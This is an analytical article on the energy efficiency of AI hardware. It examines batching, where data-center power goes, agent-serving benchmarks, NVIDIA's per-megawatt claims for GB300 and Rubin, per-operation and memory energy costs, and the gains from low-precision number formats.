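A chip answering one user at a time would run at about 0.2% of its peak. Operators avoid this by batching, or computing the next token for many users together.

Batching works less well for the largest models, most of which are mixture-of-experts models that use only some of their weights for each token. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) lists the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro at about 1.6 trillion weights, with 49 billion active per token. On average, each weight is used for only 3% of the tokens in a batch, and filling the matrix units would take a batch of nearly 15,000 tokens, shared among all the GPUs that hold the model. Each user's session also has its own stored context, the KV cache, which the chip must read again for every new token. Longer sessions need more memory and bandwidth for this cache, so fewer fit in a batch.

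*Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) describes substantial variation in how much computation agents need per unit of memory bandwidth and capacity, depending on the model and on whether the task is chatting or operating a computer. A chip with a fixed design will therefore have too little memory for some of these tasks and too little arithmetic for others.

### Where a data center's power goes

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that GPUs account for about 40% of the power used in leading AI data centers. The estimate starts with the power of the GPUs and multiplies it by three overhead factors:

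1.53 (rest of the server) × 1.14 (other computing equipment) × 1.4 (building) = 2.44

| Use | Watts per watt of GPU power | Share of facility power |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 1.00 | 41% |
| CPUs, links between chips, storage and other server parts | 0.53 | 22% |
| Switches between servers and management machines | 0.21 | 9% |
| Cooling, lighting and power losses | 0.70 | 29% |

The first two factors come from NVIDIA's specifications and reference design for its GB200 systems, not from meters at working sites. For the building's overhead at peak load, Epoch AI averaged two figures, 1.44 from the Uptime Institute and 1.35 from SemiAnalysis. Individual sites can differ considerably, since one common type of cooling plant can be up to twice as efficient as another.

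Ritchie's *How much electricity does AI consume?* gives a higher GPU share, 50–60% of the energy used in the largest cloud companies' data centers. The two estimates may be compatible, because Epoch AI's describes a site at peak operation, while energy use over a year includes cool weather and lighter loads. If building overhead averaged a factor of 1.1, the low end of Makin and Maliakkal's range, Epoch AI's other two factors would put the GPU share at 52%.

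Removing all building overhead would let an operator run at most 1.4 times as many GPUs on the same grid connection, and only 1.1 times as many at a site that is already efficient. *AI data center energy in 2026* (Mytton, 2026) similarly points out that companies saved a great deal of energy by moving from old server rooms to cloud data centers, but AI developers began in modern data centers and cannot make that saving. Further gains have to come from chips, models and better use of both.

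### How the benchmarks work

In June 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis launched AA-AgentPerf, which measures how many coding agents a system can serve per megawatt. A coding agent is a language model that completes a programming task in many steps, running tools and reading the results. *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) explains that the benchmark replays recorded sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis doubles the number of simultaneous agents until the system misses a speed target, then searches for the exact maximum. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, the easiest target requires three-quarters of requests to run at 20 tokens per second or more, and 95% to start producing output within ten seconds. The hardest requires 180 tokens per second and a start within three seconds.

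Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports launch results of 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 2,600 for the H200, a 24-fold gain. Per GPU, the figures are 57.5 and 1.4 agents, a 41-fold gain. Dividing agents per GPU by agents per megawatt implies that the GB300 system drew about 940 watts per GPU and the H200 system about 540. The H200 is rated at 700 watts, so using its rated power would have overstated its consumption by about 30%.

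For these figures, Artificial Analysis counts only the power used by the GPUs and their memory, leaving out CPUs, networking and cooling. The omission matters when comparing a rack full of networking equipment with a single server. If GPUs receive 41% of a facility's power, 61,400 agents per megawatt of GPU power becomes about 25,000 per megawatt of facility power.

The results also depend on who tuned the software. NVIDIA submitted the configurations for the B300 and GB300, whereas Artificial Analysis built those for the H200 and AMD's MI355X and cautioned that they may have more room to improve. *NVIDIA AgentPerf and the Battle to Define the Agent Infrastructure Benchmark* (Callahan, 2026) gives 91,507 agents per megawatt for the GB300 and 3,551 for the MI355X at the easiest speed target. The GB300 figure is about 50% above the launch result, perhaps because of later tuning or a different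 speed target. The 26-fold gap between the two systems is hard to attribute to the chips' arithmetic, since the datasheet FP16 efficiencies of the B300 and MI355X differ by only about 12%.

AMD does much better on a SemiAnalysis benchmark. Quilici and colleagues found that AMD's MI355X matched NVIDIA's B200 on performance per dollar with one set of serving software, until an update in late August 2026 put the B200 ahead. The comparison used single servers and did not measure performance per watt, but it suggests that tuning and the GB300's rack-scale network account for much of the 26-fold gap.

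SemiAnalysis's benchmark suite, InferenceX, runs continuously on more than 1,000 chips. Its original tests use fixed lengths, such as 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. AgentX, which the firm added in August 2026, replays its staff's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It keeps the sessions' lengths, pauses and branching but substitutes artificial text. Inputs are much longer than in AA-AgentPerf. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input, and one in ten had more than 272,000.

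AgentX testers vary the number of simultaneous sessions and plot total output against the speed each user receives, rather than setting a single pass mark. NVIDIA describes the efficiency measure as output per provisioned megawatt. Provisioned power is the power an operator must set aside for a system, which can be more than the system draws. AgentX leaves out the CPU work of running tools, because the replay only waits as long as each tool originally took. Most configurations follow public recipes, and engineers from NVIDIA and AMD have contributed improvements. According to SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX*, the firm links every result to a public log, so outsiders can check or rerun it.

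MLPerf Power, run by the industry consortium MLCommons, covers more of the hardware. For a server, testers attach a calibrated meter to the whole machine, so the reading includes CPUs, fans and power supplies but not the building's cooling. *MLPerf Power* (Tschand et al., 2024) analyzes 1,841 measurements from 60 systems, ranging from tiny sensors to data-center machines. University researchers in Edinburgh and London later released TEAS, which runs agents' tools as well as their models. It reports the time spent on each separately, according to EPCC's *TEAS Bench* (2026).

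The next table compares the GB300 generation with Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200. NVIDIA calculated the AgentX and InferenceX ratios from SemiAnalysis's benchmarks.

| Basis of comparison | Power counted | Gain per watt |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet, FP8 on both | Rated | 1.5× |
| Datasheet, FP4 against FP8 | Rated | 4.5× |
| AgentX, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Provisioned | up to 15× |
| AA-AgentPerf, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Measured, GPUs only | 24× |
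| InferenceX, DeepSeek-R1, fixed lengths | Provisioned | up to 40× |
| AgentX, Kimi K3 | Provisioned | about 80× |

An earlier NVIDIA announcement, also based on InferenceX data, reported a gain over Hopper of up to 50-fold. None of these ratios depends on the chips alone. The largest came from Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. Quilici and colleagues explain that Hopper runs it poorly partly because neither NVIDIA nor the developers of the serving software have focused on optimizing it for the older chips. An operator who replaced Hopper servers would still see a gain of that kind, but some of it would come from NVIDIA's choice of what its programmers work on.

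### How work served can outgrow FLOP

The same divergence appears in estimates of the world's total AI capacity. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Both figures include growth in the number of chips. Dividing the first by the second gives a 1.8-fold gain in the work each unit of 8-bit compute can support.

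Li's estimate uses an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as FLOP/s. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports that the index gives a GB300 GPU about 25 times the capacity of an H100, although the GB300's 8-bit speed is only 2.5 times the H100's. GPUs in GB300 racks are rated at about 1,400 watts, twice the H100's rating, so the gain per rated watt is about 12-fold. This figure is modeled, but it is close to the 15-fold gain on AgentX.

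More memory explains part of the gain. Agents send the same growing context back to the model at every step, and a system that still has the earlier part in its cache can skip processing it again. Quilici and colleagues tested servers with B200 and B300 GPUs, which have the same FP16 speed. The B300 server had room for about 43 million tokens of context in its fast memory, compared with 22 million for the B200 server. While handling 384 sessions, the B300 server had 91% of the context it needed in fast memory. The B200 server had only 73% with about half as many sessions, and fetched most of the rest from slower memory.

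Faster links between chips help by letting more GPUs share a batch. In Li's index, a GPU in a 72-GPU GB300 rack has about 1.9 times the capacity of one in an eight-GPU B300 server, according to Nexithon Technologies, although both use the same silicon.

Storage and software can raise output without changing the GPU. Nexithon Technologies describes a test in which the storage company WEKA and the cloud provider Nebius ran DeepSeek V4 Pro for eight hours on one B300 server. Adding shared flash storage for old context raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold. Without it, 60% of the server's input processing was spent on context it had already processed. WEKA sells this kind of storage, and the gain depends on how badly the server performed without it.

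The gains from caching and batching are limited. Eliminating the 60% of input processing that was repeated can reduce input processing by a factor of 2.5 at most. Once a system reuses all its old context and its batches fill the matrix units, output per joule can rise only if FLOP/J rises or the model needs fewer operations per token.

The choice of speed target can also magnify the difference between two systems. Suppose that an old system needs 5 milliseconds to read a model's weights for each token, plus 0.1 milliseconds for each user in the batch. A new system is twice as fast at both, taking 2.5 milliseconds plus 0.05. At 50 tokens per second, each token can take 20 milliseconds:

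old system: (20 − 5) ÷ 0.1 = 150 users

new system: (20 − 2.5) ÷ 0.05 = 350 users

The new system serves 2.3 times as many. At about 180 tokens per second, each token can take only 5.5 milliseconds, and the old system serves 5 while the new one serves 60, which is 12 times as many even though the new system is only twice as fast. The ratio grows without limit as the target speed approaches the old system's maximum.

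In the MLPerf figures that Nexithon Technologies cites, a Rubin system's total output fell 61-fold as speed per user rose fivefold. Serving 1,536 requests at once, the system produced 48,929 tokens per second, or 31.9 for each user. With five requests, it produced 804 tokens per second, or 160.9 for each user.

### NVIDIA's claims for Rubin

NVIDIA has advertised both 10-fold and 30-fold gains in output per megawatt for Rubin over the GB300. The 10-fold claim uses MLPerf Endpoints, a new MLCommons benchmark of agents at work, with Kimi K3 and a minimum speed of 50 tokens per second per user. Contexts in the benchmark are long, with a median that grows from about 30,000 tokens at a session's first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. NVIDIA (2026) gives the figures behind the ratio, from which the last three rows follow:

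| | GB300 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 48 | 32 |
| Simultaneous requests | 48 | 1,024 |
| Tokens per second, whole system | 2,210 | 41,414 |
| Tokens per second, each user | 56.2 | 50.4 |
| Power | 60 kW | 100.9 kW |
| Power per GPU | 1.25 kW | 3.15 kW |
| Requests per GPU | 1 | 32 |
| Joules per token | 27 | 2.4 |

The ratio of joules per token is 11, which is consistent with the claim. But the GB300 was handling a single request per GPU, so there was very little batching to spread the energy of reading the weights across requests. NVIDIA's comparison therefore measures the older system near its limit at this speed. Across the three models NVIDIA tested, the gain per kilowatt ranged from fivefold to tenfold.

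The power figures are harder to interpret. NVIDIA calls them provisioned power in one place and operating power in another. Rubin's 3.15 kilowatts per GPU must include other equipment, because the chip's highest power limit is 2.3 kilowatts. The GB300's 1.25 kilowatts is below the rated power of its GPU alone. If the GB300 figure omits equipment that the Rubin figure includes, the true gain is larger than 11-fold. When NVIDIA published the comparison on November 16, 2026, MLCommons had verified the GB300 result, but the Rubin result was still provisional.

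*Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026), published on NVIDIA's blog on August 24, announced the 30-fold claim. The claim applies to DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX, which has a median input of 88,000 tokens, at 160 tokens per second per user. That speed is more than three times the one in the MLPerf comparison, and "up to" means that the 30-fold figure is the best case. NVIDIA made the Rubin measurements itself and described them as "pending SemiAnalysis review". SemiAnalysis now lists Rubin among the chips it tests, and Koparkar wrote in November that Rubin leads on both AgentX and AA-AgentPerf, but gave no figures. Neither of NVIDIA's ratios was based on an independently verified Rubin result when the company announced it.

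A third comparison gives a smaller gain. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving models, reported in October that Rubin produced 7.8 times as much output per GPU as the GB200 on AgentX at the same speed per user. NVIDIA co-wrote the post, so this result isn't independent either. GPUs in GB200 racks are rated at about 1,200 watts, and Rubin is rated at 1,800 or 2,300 watts depending on the setting, so the gain per rated watt is about four- to fivefold. Rubin's memory bandwidth is only 2.4 times the GB200's, so larger batches, shorter number formats and new software probably account for much of the rest of the gain per GPU.

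Training gains the least from Rubin. According to Koparkar, Rubin was up to twice as fast per GPU as the GB300 in MLPerf Training, which is at best a gain of roughly 20–55% per watt after allowing for its higher rated power. Training keeps the matrix units much busier than text generation does, so it benefits less from extra memory and larger batches. For an operator with a fixed power supply, moving to Rubin could plausibly give a several-fold gain in serving agents at interactive speeds. A 30-fold gain applies only to very fast service, if at all, and neither gain would carry over to training.

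### Gains from chips and gains from models

Better models can also raise useful work per watt, which token counts don't measure because they weight every token equally. In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) divided a model's accuracy on a set of tasks by the power the chip used while running it. They tested more than 20 models small enough for personal computers, on eight kinds of accelerator, with a million real chat and reasoning questions. Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7.

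The hardware gain works out to 30% a year over two years, close to the underlying datasheet trend for a single number format. The models improved by 76% a year on the same measure. They cannot keep up that pace on a fixed set of questions, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, although harder questions would leave more room. The measure also divides by power instead of energy, so a chip that draws little power can score well even if it takes a long time to answer. On identical models, data-center accelerators scored at least 1.4 times as high as chips for personal computers, which suggests that data centers already have some of the gains still available to local machines.

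## Where the energy goes inside a chip

Fetching a 16-bit number from the main memory of NVIDIA's A100 takes about 300 times as much energy as one FP16 operation in its matrix units. Chips save energy by fetching a number once and using it many times, but some tasks allow far more reuse than others. The split of energy between arithmetic and data movement therefore depends on the task as well as the chip.

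### Energy per operation

The best-known figures date from 2014, when Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published the energy costs of basic operations on a 45-nanometer chip. Bill Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, repeated them in *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023):

| Operation, 45-nanometer chip | Picojoules |
|---|---|
| 8-bit integer addition | 0.03 |
| 8-bit integer multiplication | 0.2 |
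| FP16 addition | 0.4 |
| FP16 multiplication | 1.1 |
| FP32 multiplication | 3.7 |
| Reading 32 bits from a small on-chip memory (SRAM) | 5 |
| Reading 32 bits from separate memory chips (DRAM) | 640 |

People still cite numbers from this era as current. The 2026 survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* gives 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules for a 64-bit DRAM read in a "modern" process, but the same read takes about 750 picojoules on an H100.

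*TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures for the A100. Most come from microbenchmarks, small programs that repeat one kind of operation while a sensor records the chip's power. The last column shows how many matrix-unit operations would use the same energy.

| Step on an A100 | Picojoules per bit | Picojoules per 16-bit number or operation | Equivalent matrix operations |
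|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 operation, matrix unit | – | 0.70 | 1 |
| FP16 operation, ordinary core | – | 13.0 | 19 |
| Access to memory beside the cores | 1.6 | 25 | 36 |
| Access to the cache shared by all cores | 4.7 | 75 | 108 |
| Transfer to another GPU | 8.0 | 128 | 183 |
| Access to main memory | 13.1 | 210 | 300 |

The A100's main memory is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of DRAM chips beside the processor. The DRAM uses only 4.6 of the 13.1 picojoules per bit, and the other 8.5 are used to handle the bit inside the GPU.

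To estimate the energy of a whole task, Karfakis and colleagues multiply each cost by the number of times the step occurs and add the chip's idle power:

energy = Σ (number of events × energy per event) + idle power × time

They compared this sum with the energy that A100s used while training and running language models. The average error was between 3.0% and 6.8%, depending on the type of run. They had not adjusted the component figures to fit those runs, so the close match is good evidence that the figures are about right. Running time is a much poorer guide to energy use, since energy per GPU differed by up to 6.6-fold among runs whose times matched within 10%.

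*From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses 0.52 picojoules per FP16 matrix operation and 11.68 picojoules per bit of HBM traffic for the H100. Arithmetic energy fell by 26% from the A100 to the H100 but memory energy fell by only 11%, so moving a 16-bit value to or from HBM went from taking 300 times as much energy as one operation to about 360 times. Ho and colleagues list about 0.15 picojoules for an FP16 operation in the multiplying circuit alone, so most of the 0.52 probably goes to the registers, short wires and control circuits around the multipliers.

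### Why wires improve slowly

Lecture slides from the University of Pennsylvania calculate a wire's capacitance by treating it as one plate of a capacitor:

capacitance = ε × width × length ÷ distance to the other plate

where ε is a property of the insulator. If a new manufacturing process halves the width and the distance, the two changes cancel, and a millimeter of wire has the same capacitance as before. A wire between neighboring gates still benefits, because the gates move closer together and the wire gets shorter. A wire that crosses the chip does not, since large chips have stayed large. With the supply voltage almost fixed too, the energy per millimeter hardly changes.

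The energy needed to carry a bit across a chip follows from the earlier figure of 0.08 picojoules for charging and discharging a millimeter of wire. A random bit differs from the previous one half the time, and each change uses half of a full cycle, so the average is about 0.02 picojoules per bit per millimeter. The A100 covers 826 square millimeters, so it is about 29 millimeters across. Carrying one bit that far takes about 0.6 picojoules, which matches Ho and colleagues' figure for sending a bit across a chip. A 16-bit number takes almost 10 picojoules, enough for 14 matrix operations on the A100. Models of silicon's limits therefore include wires as well as transistors.

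Large memories also need more energy per access than small ones because the bits travel farther. Dally puts a 32-bit access at 5 picojoules for a local memory measured in kilobytes, 50 for an on-chip memory measured in megabytes, and 640 for DRAM.

*Ten Lessons from Three Generations of Google TPUs* (McLellan, 2021) summarizes a Google paper that compared the energy efficiency of 45-nanometer and 7-nanometer technology. The average operation became 2.6 times as efficient. Wires improved less than twofold per unit of length, and SRAM improved 1.3- to 2.4-fold. DRAM access improved 6.3-fold, mainly because HBM puts the memory next to the processor. Dividing Horowitz's 20 picojoules per bit by 6.3 gives 3.2 picojoules, close to the 3.44 that *RPU* (2026) cites for HBM3e, a recent version of HBM. Memory makers cannot keep repeating that gain because the memory is already only millimeters from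 the processor.

### The energy of one token

Consider an H100 running a model with 8 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits. To generate a token, it must read 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits and perform 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations, one multiplication and one addition per weight. (Vartziotis and colleagues count six operations per weight, but that is the usual figure for training, which also has to work out how to change the weights.)

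reading: 1.28 × 10¹¹ bits × 11.68 pJ ≈ 1.5 J

arithmetic: 1.6 × 10¹⁰ operations × 0.52 pJ ≈ 0.0083 J

With one user, reading the weights takes 180 times as much energy as the arithmetic. With 256 users in a batch, the chip reads the weights once and produces 256 tokens, so each token's share of the reading falls to 0.0058 joules. The arithmetic per token stays the same and becomes the larger term. The two are equal at a batch of

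(16 × 11.68) ÷ (2 × 0.52) ≈ 180 users

whatever the size of the model, provided every token uses all the weights.

Users cannot share the KV cache, which holds each session's earlier context. Suppose the model has 32 layers, each of which stores 2,048 16-bit numbers per token of context. A session of 1,000 tokens then adds about 130 megabytes of reading for every new token:

| Millijoules per token | One user, no context | 256 users, no context | 256 users, 1,000 tokens of context each |
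|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 1,495 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Reading context | 0 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Arithmetic | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Total | 1,503 | 14.2 | 26.4 |
| Share of arithmetic | 0.6% | 59% | 32% |

Batching cuts the energy per token about 100-fold, but even a short context makes data movement the largest use of energy again. With the much longer contexts of coding agents, reading the cache can take most of the energy unless the model stores its context more compactly.

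The table leaves out idle power and waste. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) calculates that an H100 drawing its full 700 watts while reading memory at top speed would use 26.1 picojoules per bit, more than twice the energy used by the HBM alone. At that rate, the single user's token would take 3.3 joules. Small batches also waste arithmetic. Matrix units work on blocks of fixed size and fill the empty places with zeros, and operations on those zeros still use about half the normal energy. In tests with an 8-billion-weight model on an A100, Karfakis and colleagues found that the chip performed up to 64 times as many matrix operations as needed. The padding and the resulting data traffic used up to a fifth of the energy above idle.

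Estimates for other kinds of hardware agree on the single-user case. *Any-Rate* (2026), which covers small accelerators with external DRAM, puts computation at no more than 0.2% of the energy per token. *Sangam* (2025) models a design that places computing circuits beside the DRAM, and even there, computation and communication together take only about 5–20%. Opening and reading the memory cells still takes energy, however short a distance the data then travels.

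### When arithmetic dominates

Training, and reading a user's prompt, involve large matrix multiplications in which the chip can reuse each number thousands of times. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, measured a multiplication of two 8,192-by-8,192 grids of 8-bit numbers on NVIDIA's B200. Data movement accounted for only 17.9% of the energy:

| Data movement on a B200 | Share of total energy |
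|---|---|
| Reading the shared cache | 8.0% |
| Reading HBM | 3.8% |
| Transfers between the GPU's two silicon dies | 3.1% |
| Delivery to the processor blocks | 3.0% |

The remaining 82% covers arithmetic, other instructions and background power. The H100's figures are consistent with this. At its peak rate of 989 TFLOP/s and 0.52 picojoules per operation, its matrix units would use about 510 watts, or 73% of the rated power. The common claim that moving data takes more energy than computing is true of a single fetch compared with a single operation, and of generating text for a few users, but not of well-organized training.

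Even so, data movement slows training when power is short. A B200 running a large matrix multiplication reaches its 1,000-watt limit and lowers its clock to stay within it. The running time is then roughly the energy needed divided by the power limit, so saving energy shortens it. Liu and colleagues rewrote the multiplication to work on wider blocks so that it fetched each number fewer times. Data movement fell to 12.6% of the original energy total, and the program ran about 5% faster than NVIDIA's best version even though it needed slightly more clock cycles. Across 60 matrix shapes, the average speedup was 4.9% on the B200 and 6.6% on the H100 NVL.

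Removing all 17.9% would make this kind of work only 1.22 times as efficient, so larger gains in training must come from arithmetic that uses less energy.

### What produced the past gains

Dally attributes a roughly thousandfold rise in performance to four sources. Performance rose from about 4 trillion operations per second on the K20X of 2012 to 4,000 trillion on the H100, counting sparsity.

| Source | Factor | Scope for repeating it |
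|---|---|---|
| Shorter number formats (FP32 to 8 bits) | 16 | Ends when formats cannot get shorter |
| Complex instructions | 12.5 | Almost used up |
| Manufacturing process (28 to 5 nanometers) | 2.5 | Continues, but slowly |
| Sparsity | 2 | Needs models with more zeros |
| Total | 1,000 | |

The thousandfold gain described in NVIDIA's *Heeding Huang's Law* is in inference performance per GPU, not in efficiency. The K20X was rated at 235 watts and the H100 at 700, so peak speed per rated watt rose about 340-fold, or 170-fold without sparsity. Dally's list doesn't count the threefold rise in power separately, so one or more of its factors must include it. The factors are therefore a poor basis for calculating FLOP/J, though they are a sound guide to the order of importance.

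The factor for number formats is plausible because, in Horowitz's table, an 8-bit multiplication uses about one-eighteenth as much energy as an FP32 multiplication. A multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of digits.

Complex instructions save energy by spreading the cost of giving an order. Before a chip can multiply, it has to fetch the instruction, decode it and collect the numbers. Dally puts this overhead at 30 picojoules on a 45-nanometer GPU, however much arithmetic the instruction contains:

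| Instruction | Arithmetic (pJ) | Overhead as share of total |
|---|---|---|
| One FP16 multiplication and addition | 1.5 | 95% |
| Four-element FP16 dot product | 6 | 83% |
| FP16 matrix multiplication | 110 | 21% |
| 8-bit integer matrix multiplication | 160 | 16% |

If the FP16 matrix instruction covers the 128 operations of a four-by-four multiplication, energy per operation falls from about 16 picojoules to 1.1, a 14-fold saving. The measured gap between ordinary cores and matrix units on the A100 is about 19-fold, so Dally's explanation fits the measurement well. Designers could make this saving only once, because eliminating the remaining overhead, 16% of the energy, would improve efficiency by a factor of just 1.19.

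Google obtained the same saving with a systolic array, a grid in which each multiplier connects only to its neighbors and passes numbers directly to them, so the wires are short. *Architectures for the AI Era* (Jouppi, 2025) reports that a 256-by-256 array reuses each fetched number more than 100 times and cuts the energy overhead per operation more than tenfold.

The manufacturing process contributed only a factor of 2.5 over about ten years, or less than 10% a year. Yet FP16 computation per watt rose 3.4-fold from the V100 to the H100, after matrix units were introduced. Either newer manufacturing processes reduced energy use more than they increased speed, or designers kept finding improvements that Dally's four categories do not list separately.

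### More memory and closer memory

Reading from the memory beside the A100's cores takes an eighth as much energy as reading from HBM, so a larger on-chip memory would save energy if it let the chip fetch less from HBM. But on-chip memory is made of SRAM, which has become hard to shrink. From TPU v2 to Ironwood, peak 16-bit speed rose 50-fold, while on-chip memory grew only fourfold, to 128 megabytes. Jouppi and colleagues attribute the difference to SRAM density growing more slowly than logic density. The 128 megabytes can hold the block of numbers a chip is working on, but the 8-billion-weight model above would need more than 100 times that space.

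More HBM can save energy indirectly. Karfakis and colleagues modeled the effect of doubling an A100's memory capacity, memory bandwidth or arithmetic speed. With the software settings unchanged, none of these changes saved more than 6% of the energy per token. When the researchers adjusted the settings to suit the new hardware, doubling capacity saved 28% in training, because the chips could store results they previously had to recompute. In text generation, doubling arithmetic speed saved 31% and doubling bandwidth saved 26%, mostly by allowing larger batches at the same speed per user.

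Capacity can even outweigh energy per bit. The same researchers compared HBM with two cheaper types of memory at equal bandwidth, for a model with 235 billion weights:

| Memory | Capacity per GPU | Picojoules per bit |
|---|---|---|
| HBM in the GPU's package | 40 GB | 13.1 |
| GDDR7 on the circuit board | 128 GB | 18.5 |
| LPDDR5X reached over links | 640 GB | 24.0 |

Above 20 tokens per second per user, HBM produced 12–15% more tokens per joule than GDDR7. At lower speeds, GDDR7 produced up to 2.3 times as many as HBM because it had room for larger batches. Below 6 tokens per second, LPDDR5X produced the most.

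*RPU* proposes the opposite trade, a smaller HBM with shorter internal wires. In its energy model, reading the DRAM cells takes 0.18 picojoules per bit, while each millimeter of wire adds 0.2 and each layer of the stack adds 0.148, so most of the energy goes to moving the data. A stack of only 768 megabytes would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3e, at 1.81 times the price per gigabyte. An existing GPU would benefit less. The H100 uses 11.68 picojoules per bit to read memory, mostly outside the HBM stack, so saving 2 picojoules would cut the total by about 17%.

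Stacking DRAM directly on the processor would shorten the wires further. Memory bandwidth per watt has grown 19.4% a year among NVIDIA's top GPUs, far more slowly than arithmetic per watt, and stacking is the main candidate for closing the gap. *TokenJoule* simulates an A100 with stacked DRAM and a power limit of 250 watts instead of 400. In the simulation, it generates text 1.85 times as fast as the ordinary A100 and trains 1.17 times as fast. Relative to the power limits, performance per watt rises about 3-fold for generation and 1.9-fold for training. The true gain for generation is probably smaller, because an ordinary A100 often draws less than its limit when generating text.

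*Upright DRAM on Logic* (2026) is less encouraging for an operator short of power, because the design it models gets more work out of each package but little more out of each watt. Cubes of DRAM stand on edge on the processor, with about three times the bandwidth of HBM placed beside it. The links use 1.0 picojoules per bit instead of 1.3, but the memory's energy per token falls only from 44.7 to 43.9 millijoules. Total energy per token falls 13%, mostly because the processor finishes sooner and so draws power for less time. Two conventional packages with about the same combined power as one of the new ones serve 0.8 to 1.1 times as many tokens as it does, if communication between the two is generously assumed to add no overhead.

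The other obstacle is heat, because a processor warms the memory stacked on top of it. Karfakis and colleagues set their 250-watt limit to keep the power per square millimeter no higher than in an ordinary A100 package.

### Electrical and optical links

Sending a bit between A100s takes about 8 picojoules, within the range of 1 to 10 picojoules that Ho and colleagues give for sending a bit off a chip. Copper wires lose more of a signal over longer distances and at higher data rates, so long links need extra energy to drive the signal and to recover it at the other end. Light in a glass fiber loses very little over the length of a data center, so nearly all of an optical link's energy goes into converting between electricity and light.

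Google's TPUs communicate electrically within a rack of 64 chips, which Jouppi and colleagues describe as the best balance of cost and performance, and optically between racks. Since TPU v4, the switches between racks have used tiny mirrors to redirect the light without converting it back into electrical signals.

In most optical networks, the converters are plug-in modules at the edge of a switch, so the signal must first cross the circuit board through copper. Co-packaged optics puts the converters in the same package as the chip, which shortens the copper path to millimeters. NVIDIA announced network switches of this kind in March 2025 and claimed they were 3.5 times as power-efficient as the conventional design. Epoch AI estimates that switches between servers, together with management machines, use about 9% of a data center's power. Even if the claimed improvement applied to all of that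 equipment, it would save only about 6% of the facility's power.

Building optics into the GPU would save little energy directly. An H100 can send 450 gigabytes a second to other GPUs, which would take about 29 watts at the A100's 8 picojoules per bit, or 4% of the chip's rated power. Optical links could save more by reaching farther than copper, which would let more GPUs share a batch, so that each read of the weights would serve more users.

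## Experiments with low-precision arithmetic

Shorter number formats produced the largest of the past gains Dally listed, but few bits are left to remove. NVIDIA has already trained a model with 550 billion weights mostly in 4-bit arithmetic, with little loss of quality. Further gains depend on whether the energy saved by removing each additional bit outweighs the loss of model quality.

### Why fewer bits take less energy

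A simple multiplier combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so multiplying two n-digit binary numbers takes n² one-bit products. In a floating-point format, the circuit multiplies only the significant digits this way and adds the exponents. BF16 numbers have eight significant digits, including one that is implied rather than stored, and need 64 one-bit products. The usual FP8 layout has four digits and needs 16 products, while FP4 has two and needs four. Each step down in precision therefore shrinks the core of the multiplier to about a quarter of its size.

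The energy of a whole operation falls more slowly. Wang, Bishop and Li (2026), in *MFSA*, designed a matrix unit for a 28-nanometer process and simulated its power in each format, using numbers taken from a real language model:

| Format | Digits | One-bit products | Picojoules per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 24 | 576 | 3.68 |
| FP16 | 11 | 121 | 1.83 |
| BF16 | 8 | 64 | 1.80 |
| FP8 | 4 | 16 | 0.90 |
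| FP4 | 2 | 4 | 0.45 |

FP16 needs almost twice as many one-bit products as BF16 but only 2% more energy, so the core of the multiplier cannot account for most of the energy used. The unit also lines up the products and adds them to a running total, which it keeps in 32 bits whatever the input format. It handles short formats by splitting one wide multiplier into two, four or eight narrow ones. Each halving of the bits doubles the number of operations, while power stays near 1.85 watts.

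Other designs show the same shift away from the multiplier. In *Jack Unit* (2025), the multiplier's core accounts for 71% of the power in BF16 but only 47% in FP8. The accumulator, the circuit that holds the running total, grows only in proportion to the number of bits. According to *Learning from Students* (2024), an FP4 unit that adds without rounding has an accumulator 13.8% larger than its multiplier. Shortening the accumulator is therefore another way to save energy. *MIAO* (2026) reports that cutting the accumulator's stored digits from seven to five reduces the energy of an array with FP8 inputs by 13.9%.

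Data movement shrinks almost in proportion to the number of bits used for each value. The reduction is slightly smaller in four-bit formats because they group numbers into blocks and store a shared scale factor for each block. *Unveiling the Potential of Quantization with MXFP4* (2026) counts 72 bits for a block of 16 numbers with an 8-bit scale, or 4.5 bits per number. At the H100's 11.68 picojoules per bit, reading a weight from memory takes 187 picojoules in a 16-bit format and 53 in this one, a 3.6-fold reduction. This reduction doesn't require 4-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek-V4, for example, stores the weights of its experts in FP4 and converts them to FP8 for the calculation, as Wang and colleagues describe.

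### What chips gain from halving the bits

Most chips only double their speed when the number of bits halves, even though the multiplier core shrinks fourfold, probably because of the wires and registers. A 64-bit bundle of wires delivers four 16-bit numbers, eight 8-bit numbers or sixteen 4-bit numbers, so doubling the speed keeps the flow of bits into the matrix unit constant. The exceptions are chips whose designers gave one format more circuitry than another. The table combines figures from Wang and colleagues and from *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an NVIDIA study.

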